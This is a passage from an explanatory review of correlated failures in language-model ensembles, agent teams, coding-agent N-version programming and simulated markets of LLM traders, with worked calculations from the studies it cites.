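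No team could have more than three forecasts from one model, so five forecasts from the best model were never tested as a team. A separate test partly fills this gap by comparing mixtures with the average of three forecasts from a single model. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the special model gained about 2.7. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mixtures on the same questions they used to score them, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on new questions.

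These results favour mixing models that are about equally good and make different mistakes. Mixing can backfire when the weaker models agree with one another. If a model that is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two that are right 60 per cent of the time and always agree, the team is right 60 per cent of the time. *RAL2M* (2026) warns of this problem and notes that simple voting often barely improves on the strongest single model. (The next section looks at how often separately built programs share mistakes.)

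### When the agents have to act

Most of these tests involve answering a question once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and teams with equal computing budgets on tasks that take many steps, such as browsing the web and fixing software. The best kind of team did 81 per cent better than one agent at financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse at planning in a game. Teams tended to do worse than one agent when that agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. On such tasks, one agent may do better than both the two mixed agents and the sixteen identical ones.

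Mixed teams can also coordinate less well. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six teams of three different models scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination, on average, than the same models in uniform teams, though they usually scored higher on the basic tasks. The mixed teams' scores also depended on which model took which role. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller Gemma models scored 5.0 per cent on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 per cent with Gemini as the miner. The uniform teams averaged 11.9 per cent.

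Pairing a strong model with a weak one has had mixed results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that such a pair did worse than two weak models on some tasks, apparently because the weak model misread or ignored the strong one's complicated reasoning. But in *AgentFugue* (2026), where agents shared notes through a common memory, every model benefited from a mixed team, and the weaker ones gained most. How agents pass on their work may therefore matter as much as the gap in ability.

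### Small models in two of three roles

A mixed team can also be worth building because it is cheaper, even if it is no more accurate. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three agents to answer questions by searching for evidence. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. One team used a 7-billion-parameter model in every role. Another used that model only for the verifier and a 3-billion-parameter model for the other two roles. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the mixed team cost 41.8 per cent less to run and took 31.6 per cent less time.

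The cost figure depends on market prices, which were $0.30 per million tokens (pieces of text) for the larger model and $0.06 for the smaller, so the smaller model saves 80 per cent on every token it handles. The two teams used about the same number of tokens, so a total saving of 41.8 per cent means the small models handled roughly half of them. The saving would be smaller in a team whose verifier handled most of the tokens.

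Feng and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier is enough to maintain the quality of the team's decisions. Putting the larger model in one of the other roles would test whether it is best used as the verifier. The team also relies on complementary specialisation, so no other agent can replace the verifier if it fails.

The training method can make a team of separate models look far worse than it is. A common method scores each attempt as (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the average and spread of rewards across a group of attempts. When the three roles used separate copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, the team trained this way stopped calling its search agent and averaged 28.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.5 per cent for a team whose agents shared one copy. Feng and colleagues then calculated μ and σ separately for each agent, using only the steps in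 which that agent was active. Accuracy rose to 43.8 per cent with separate copies and 42.5 per cent with a shared one.

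## Software written in several versions: do different authors fail independently?

Mixing language models helps most when they make different mistakes. Software engineers have faced the same problem since the late 1970s with N-version programming, in which N teams separately write a program to the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. This form of diverse redundancy lets the other programs outvote one that goes wrong.

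If three programs fail independently and each is wrong on one input in a thousand, two or more will be wrong on the same input only about three times in a million. The drawback was that N programs cost around N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, notes that language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to try writing many versions.

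### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points and checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, before deciding whether to launch an interceptor.

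The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic Knight and Leveson report implies that this would have happened on about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so they rejected independence. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

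Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. Both programs failed on 325 of the same inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student left out one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line, where the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed it to a poor grasp of geometry and not to the specification, which earlier researchers had used and helped to correct.

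Majority votes among three of these programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). But some trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular trio. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for other applications.

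### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors work completely separately. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. If two programs come from authors picked at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

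P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty, a measure of how much some inputs are harder than others. Independence predicts only the first term. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real program.

Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. But both can fail only on a hard input, where they do so with probability 0.1² = 0.01. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, ten times higher. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 1 per cent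 to 10 per cent.

A single version fails with probability 0.01. A system that takes a majority vote of three versions fails with probability 0.0028, but would fail with probability 0.0003 if the versions failed independently. Voting is still worthwhile, though it removes about 72 per cent of failures instead of 97 per cent.

The shortfall grows when an application needs extreme reliability. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case where a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, although five would be enough if versions failed independently. On inputs where θ is above one half, voting makes failure more likely, as it does for copies of a language model on questions the model usually gets wrong.

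These formulas describe averages over all the pairs or trios of programs that might have been written. Two particular programs could have bugs that never coincide, and an engineer who has both can test them together. But as Littlewood and colleagues point out, engineers usually can't estimate θ for a new project, because that would take many separately written programs.

### Different methods as well as different authors

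Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the authors come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

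The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so programs written by deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the earlier example, suppose each method has its own hard tenth of the inputs. If the two sets of hard inputs are identical, both programs fail together with probability 0.001, as before. If the sets share half their inputs, the probability falls to 0.0005. If they share a tenth, the pair does as well as it would if failures were independent, and with less overlap it does better. With no overlap, the programs never fail together.

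*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to an AI model that writes code and another that checks it. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the two models failed independently. This ratio is 10 in the first case above, 1 when failures are independent and 0 when they never coincide.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether writing software in several versions is worthwhile. Airbus did so for its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

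### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study used the original specification and five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, which ran 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-input trial.

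| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Coincident failures were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. This ratio understates the overlap, because the worst program failed so often that many of its failures would have coincided with others' by chance. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

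Using different languages or agent systems did not remove the overlap in failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages (55 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems (55 per cent) and 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65 per cent).

Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this bug would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6, and translating it from Python to Rust would not fix the error.

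Ron and colleagues then tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The researchers consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting the single worst program. The other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. Voting dealt well with unusual mistakes but badly with one shared bug, which caused almost all the remaining failures. The published totals fit a group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. At least two of these programs appear in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios, which gives an average of 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131 failures per trio, matching the mean that Ron and colleagues report.

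The study used only one specification. It ran each combination of agent, model and language once, so another set of runs would probably give different counts. The problem is well known, so it may have been in the models' training data. But Ghanem notes that a second study in 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents and also found substantial correlated failure.

### When language models choose the same wrong answer

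Evidence from multiple-choice tests covers many more models and questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
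| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Knight and Leveson instead measured how often programs fail on the same input. Both measures matter for a vote. If two of three models choose the same wrong answer, they outvote the third. If they choose different wrong answers and the third is right, the vote is a three-way tie, which at least alerts the user to a problem.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A designer who picks models from different companies could therefore still end up with two that are nearly the same.

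More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues allowed for shared companies and architectures. Better models may therefore make a mixed team less diverse. Part of this may come from the questions, though. Two accurate models are both wrong mainly on hard questions, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Random guessing is a low baseline for such questions, so not all of the agreement above it shows that the models are alike. (Shared errors can also make models that act as judges too generous to similar models, which matters for supervision.)

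Some questions seem hard for every model, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Faulty answer keys might account for some of these failures. Even when every model failed a question, they did not always choose the same wrong answer, although they agreed more often than if they had chosen at random.

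Shared training data can give models the same blind spots. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analysed simple classifiers trained on a single dataset. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a dataset of n random examples contains no such cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37 per cent, and tripling the number of examples cuts it to about 5 per cent. If the cases are missing, every classifier trained on the data may get them wrong, and retraining with new random settings does not help. Retraining can help when the data contain the necessary information but some training runs fail to learn it.

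### Which differences predict separate failures

A designer who cannot rely on company names needs some other way to find models that fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one in the patterns of ordinary text. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the answers using a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

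NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 1,300 bytes, the answers share many patterns and the distance is 0.3. If it compresses to 2,000 bytes, they share none and the distance is 1.

Two texts can also differ on this measure simply because they use different characters. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the shuffled texts. They interpret what remains as a sign that different processes produced the texts, although it does not show how the models work internally.

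They then tested the models on ten separate benchmarks and measured how often each pair chose the same wrong answer. They adjusted this for each model's error rate and for how often the other models chose each wrong answer, to account for tempting answers.

Pairs of models with a greater corrected distance shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 after allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their answers. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the uncertainty range included zero on six of them. The excess of shared errors over chance was 0.167 in the closest group of pairs and about half that, 0.086, in the most distant group, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

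Differences in meaning predicted almost nothing after allowing for accuracy (correlation −0.019). This fits the earlier result that personas made agents' answers look much more diverse but barely improved their accuracy.

The new measure is still a poor predictor of how many errors any particular pair of models will share, since a rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ranks. It also depends on the shuffling correction, without which greater distance went with slightly more shared errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team chosen for its distance would give better answers. A designer with enough questions with known answers could measure the models' shared errors directly, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs.

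## Markets of language-model traders: when agents err together

A market price combines traders' opinions much as a vote does, because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. A market can therefore produce a sensible price even if most traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent and cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that traders running the same language model may share their mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with simulated traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and concluded that improving the individual models can make the whole market worse.

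### The two parts of a trade

Suppose an asset has a true value F and a current price P, so the gap between them is G = F − P. In each round, trader i places an order aᵢ, which is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and the price moves by the average order. Ross and colleagues split each order into two parts:

aᵢ = λᵢG + rᵢ

The first part moves the price towards the true value. The number λᵢ is the slope of the straight line that best fits the trader's orders to the gap. The remainder, rᵢ, is the rest of the order, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to market gossip. If the asset is worth 120, the price is 100 and λᵢ is 0.5, a trader who orders 13 units has a corrective part of 10 and a remainder of 3. The remainder need not be a mistake, since a trader who has run out of cash, for example, cannot buy however cheap the asset is.

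The remainders do little harm if they cancel out. Suppose each has variance σ² and the average correlation between two traders' remainders is ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average of N remainders adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, and divides the total by N²:

Var(r̄) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders join the market, but the second does not depend on N, so it sets a floor on the variance. In the experiment described below, a single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

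| Traders | Variance of the average remainder | If remainders were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Averaging eight traders already gives most of the available benefit. Adding more never makes the average steadier than that of about 2.1 independent traders (0.021/0.010).

### Do better models agree more?

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part of the average explained by the price gap, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

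Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by people's ratings of the models' answers (p = 0.001) or by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001). Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference (p = 0.39 and 0.28).

The finding about companies is weak. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, and any seven of those eight include only three same-company pairs. With so few pairs, only a very large difference would have shown up. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in a much larger comparison that the company did matter.

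The finding about capability is stronger and matches theirs, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect many of them. It is also unclear how much of the agreement is error, because the researchers removed only the response to the price gap, and the scenarios contained other information. If two good models both give weight to an analyst's warning, the remaining parts of their responses will be correlated whether or not the analyst is right.

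A higher correlation can come with a lower floor, because the floor is ρσ² and a better model may have a smaller σ². If ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² fell by two thirds, the floor would drop by a third. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both ρ and σ², but they give one floor for the whole panel and do not show that it is higher for better models.

### Faster towards the right price, or the wrong one

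Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market mixed traders from one model family with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random, and the researchers varied the proportions.

Adding language-model traders brought the price closer to the true value. In markets made up entirely of them, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error was smaller for models that responded more strongly to the gap between price and true value (λ was 1.51, 1.25 and 1.15, respectively). Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded the most cautiously and had the largest error.

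In another set of runs, every trader read eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was neutral, with no consistent direction, all three models still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did. When all eight pieces claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, adding language-model traders increased the error. In markets without noise traders, the error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 per cent under neutral commentary to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet under the misleading commentary.

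A simplified calculation shows why the same traders can help in one case and do harm in the other. Suppose that when all the traders are language models, they move the price a fifth of the way each round towards what they think the asset is worth, and that noise traders have no effect on average. If the price is 100 and the language models correctly value the asset at 120, three rounds reduce the error from 20 to 10.2. If half the traders are noise traders, the price moves only a tenth of the way each round, and the error is still 14.6 after three rounds.

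Now suppose the price is already correct at 120, but commentary convinces the language-model traders that this is 25 per cent too high and the asset is worth 96. After three rounds, the error is 11.7 if they make up the whole market and 6.5 if they make up half of it. The price moves faster when traders respond strongly and in the same way, and whether it moves towards the true value or away from it depends on the accuracy of their information.

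The test was severe because the commentary was unanimous and constant. It also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience. Each condition was run only three times. A real market would also include people and programs that had not read the commentary, and they could profit by buying the underpriced asset.

### What the formulas imply about mixing models

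Ross and colleagues argue that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated failures. None of their markets contained two model families, so this argument rests on the 21 pairs of different models. The pairs show that some correlated error remains when models are mixed, but not how much more there would be with copies of one model. A designer needs that comparison to judge whether mixing is worthwhile.

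The paper's appendix gives formulas for mixed markets. It divides the remainder into a part that all traders share, with variance σₚ², a part shared only within a model family, with variance σₐ², and a part unique to each trader. If a large population is split equally among K families, the unique parts cancel out and the family parts partly cancel, so the floor becomes

σₚ² + σₐ²/K

Mixing therefore lowers the floor whenever families have habits of their own, but cannot bring it below σₚ².

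*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for a different kind of market, in which agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it found that the correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models. If these figures reflect the parts in the formula and the total variance is 1, σₚ² is 0.40 and σₐ² is 0.28. The floor would then be 0.68 with one family, 0.54 with two and 0.47 with four.

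Ten copies of one model count as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models count as 2.2, by the measure of effective agents used earlier for debates. A team of ten split evenly between two models counts as about 1.7, because 20 of its 45 pairs of agents use the same model. Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right on 66.0 to 69.6 per cent of questions, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent.

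Begin and colleagues also found that some of the agreement probably comes from a training step many developers use, in which a model learns to prefer answers that human or automated judges rate more highly. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Accuracy also rose, by 10 percentage points in the larger model. These results fit the suggestion by Ross and colleagues that such training makes capable models respond alike, although the results come from copies of one model, not models from different companies.

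The appendix treats misleading commentary as part of what all traders share, so that mixing models cannot remove its effect. This assumes that every model family reacts to it the same way, but the three families in the simulation did not. In the simplified calculation, if half the traders rejected the commentary and responded as strongly as the other half, the price would settle at 108, halfway between the two beliefs. Mixing would help to the extent that some models were less easily misled.

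According to the same appendix, the simulated traders also behaved alike because they all started with the same cash and holdings, so they tended to reach their limits at the same time. Giving them different starting portfolios would reduce this without adding a second model.

### Markets that did mix models

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran mixed markets in which 24 agents, four from each of six models, traded an asset that was always worth 14. The price stayed near 14 in two of the three runs, and a bubble formed in the other. The average squared error was 5.86. Markets with only one model had errors from 0.54 to 26.4, with an average of about 9.0. The mixed markets did better than this average but worse than four of the six single-model markets.

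Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used a similar market with newer models and paired 12 agents from one model with 12 from another. The table shows some of the results, again as average squared errors.

| Model | On its own | In mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 8.3 |
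| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

The error fell for six of the 14 models and rose for eight. Mixing mostly helped models that produced large bubbles on their own and hurt those that had priced the asset almost perfectly, as averaging their beliefs would. But the numbers depend heavily on the details of the experiment. On its own, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an error of 18.5 in this study and 0.54 in the study by Henning and colleagues, although the asset had the same value, dividends and interest rate in both.

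Averaging also assumes that agents keep their beliefs when they meet others, and some do not. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the price depends on the average of six agents' forecasts. They chose six models, two of which always produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves and four of which never did. When one agent from each model traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the mixed team was much harder to predict than any of the uniform ones.

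In a study by Saxena and colleagues, some trading agents changed their strategy in response to the price. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast a price at or very near the true value when all the traders were copies of the same model. When either one was put in a market with five bubble-forming Qwen agents, it began to follow the trend, because it earned more by predicting the bubble than by ignoring it. Adding Gemini made the bubbles sharper and moved their average peak from 6.6 periods to 6.1, while adding GPT-5 Mini delayed it to 9.2. A designer therefore cannot predict how a mixed market will behave just by testing each model with its own copies. Mixing does not always make the outcome unpredictable, though, since all the markets with five Qwen agents produced bubbles. The study also tested only one market with six different models.

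### When only some of the models trade

A model's share of the orders in a market can also differ from its share of the agents. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents each from Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When a company announced layoffs in plain factual language, Mistral agents traded on 14.0 per cent of their opportunities, Qwen agents on 48.0 per cent and Llama agents on 18.0 per cent. Mistral therefore supplied 14/(14 + 48 + 18) = 17.5 per cent of the orders, although it ran a third of the agents. When a longer version explained the consequences and described other traders' reactions, Mistral agents traded on 74.7 per cent of their opportunities and supplied 57.4 per cent of the orders. Since they only bought, the market went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

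Mixing still usually prevented completely one-sided trading. After a company announced that it would issue new shares, agents in all-Mistral markets submitted only buy orders, and agents in all-Qwen markets submitted only sell orders. Of the 30 mixed markets, 4 were one-sided. The agents could not see one another's reasoning, so they did not have to copy each other to trade alike. Li and Bandyopadhyay mention a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than human professionals did. The mixed-market experiment does not show whether mixing made prices more accurate, because large standing orders kept the price almost fixed.

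### A common trigger

Mixing different models offers little protection against an event that makes them all react the same way. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three models responded to news and price changes, then simulated hundreds of agents that followed those responses. All three models sold everything after a false headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 93 per cent of runs when all followed DeepSeek's responses, and in 92 per cent when the three models were mixed.

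Mixing models helped more when the trigger was a falling price. Without any language-model agents, a simulated sell-off lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3 per cent. With 400 mixed agents instead, the fall was 12.8 per cent, smaller because a third of them followed a model that does not sell when prices drop.

Other differences between agents reduced crashes after the false headline more than a change of model did. With DeepSeek alone, dividing 200 agents among five investor personas cut the share of runs with a market crash from 93 to 4 per cent, because the long-term and value investors held on to their shares. Unlike the personas in the voting tests, these changed what an agent was trying to do. They only raised the number of agents needed for a crash, however, and 400 agents still caused one in every run. Letting each agent decide on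 its own cycle of between one and ten minutes cut crashes with 400 agents from all runs to 13 per cent.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating AI services that manage people's savings. The simulated agents followed equations and did not call a language model. With a correlation of 0.48 between providers, the same figure that the panel of seven models implies, the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors at the current concentration of chatbot use, and would be equivalent to those of 3.5 if use were spread evenly over very many providers. But spreading clients over more providers changed the worst market-wide selling by only 0.2 per cent. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Automatic rules that sell when prices become volatile caused the market-wide selling, and these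 rules were similar across providers. Varying them, spreading trades over several days and limiting trading under stress together reduced the selling by 63 per cent.

In Kohli's model, having more providers did limit the damage from tampering with one provider's model. That damage was about 5.7 times as large at current market concentration as in a market with many providers.

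## Supervising teams of AI agents: shared habits, assigned roles and similar judges

A company that runs a team of language-model agents has to direct them and check their work. Using one model for the whole team should make this easier, since the company has only one set of habits to learn. Few studies have tested this by comparing uniform teams with mixed ones. Most recent research on supervising agents used the same model for every agent in a team, so it shows how such teams go wrong but not whether mixing models would help.

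### Telling agents to match or to differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a simple two-player game. Without communicating, each player answers 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. In one version, any valid answer will do. In another, the players earn a reward only if they give the same answer, and in a third only if they give different ones. Each of 16 language models answered every question 50 times in each version, while each of 301 people played only one version.

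They scored the players by their agreement rate, the probability that two of them give the same answer. If one player gives answer r with probability pᵣ and the other with probability qᵣ, the rate is

Σ pᵣqᵣ, summed over all answers.

Suppose a model names Paris 80 per cent of the time and Tokyo 20 per cent. Two copies of it agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The model and a partner with the opposite preference agree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

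| Version of the game | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at matching each other but much worse at differing. Pairing different models reduced failures to differ from 27 to 9 per cent, but also reduced successful matches from 72 to 53 per cent. The easier kind of pair to direct therefore depends on whether the agents are told to match or to differ.

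The models' written reasoning shows that when they had to differ, they rightly looked for an obscure answer, but copies that reason alike can still settle on the same one. Agreement varied widely between models, from 11 per cent for copies of DeepSeek-R1 to 93 per cent for copies of Gemma3-27B. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average, but telling it to list many valid answers and pick one at random helped. Two players who choose letters of the alphabet at random match only one time in 26, or about 4 per cent, so in theory identical agents could do as well as people if they randomised properly.

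The same weakness matters when a supervisor sends every agent the same message, much as one radio signal sends identical robots the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a setting with nine jobs and two options, A with room for six and B with room for two. In all 24 runs where the agents shared a record of an earlier success, every agent chose A, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. The study also tested a rule that gives each agent a private number and sends those with numbers below 0.22 to B. If nine agents follow that rule and their numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, they complete about 7.4 jobs on average. This remedy is similar to numbering robots that share a policy.

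*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that a shared warning also led to a costly collective response. Groups that combined people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone, but this comparison does not show what effect adding a second model, rather than people, would have had.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

A supervisor can avoid some coordination problems by using a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users competed for resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The study varied the number of agents and who they worked for, but did not compare uniform with mixed teams.

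| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merging software fixes before a deadline | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In each cell, the first figure is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5. For the first two tasks, the figures are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which an agent booked the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient who lost their slot. The agents in these teams could message each other.

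The single agent had no one to coordinate with, and it also had better information because it received every user's request. But missing information does not fully explain the gap. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent told to prioritise the most valuable jobs helped teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but the largest teams still did not.

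The clinic example best supports the idea that one fix can serve a whole uniform team. Every agent received the same three instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet, higher than for the single agent. The two models had failed in different ways, though. Opus tended to book patients on a later day, while Sonnet tended to offer a waiting list or advice instead. All three sets of instructions tested worked about equally well for Opus, but changing one instruction lowered Sonnet's success to 82.9 per cent. A clinic that used both models would have to test its instructions on each.

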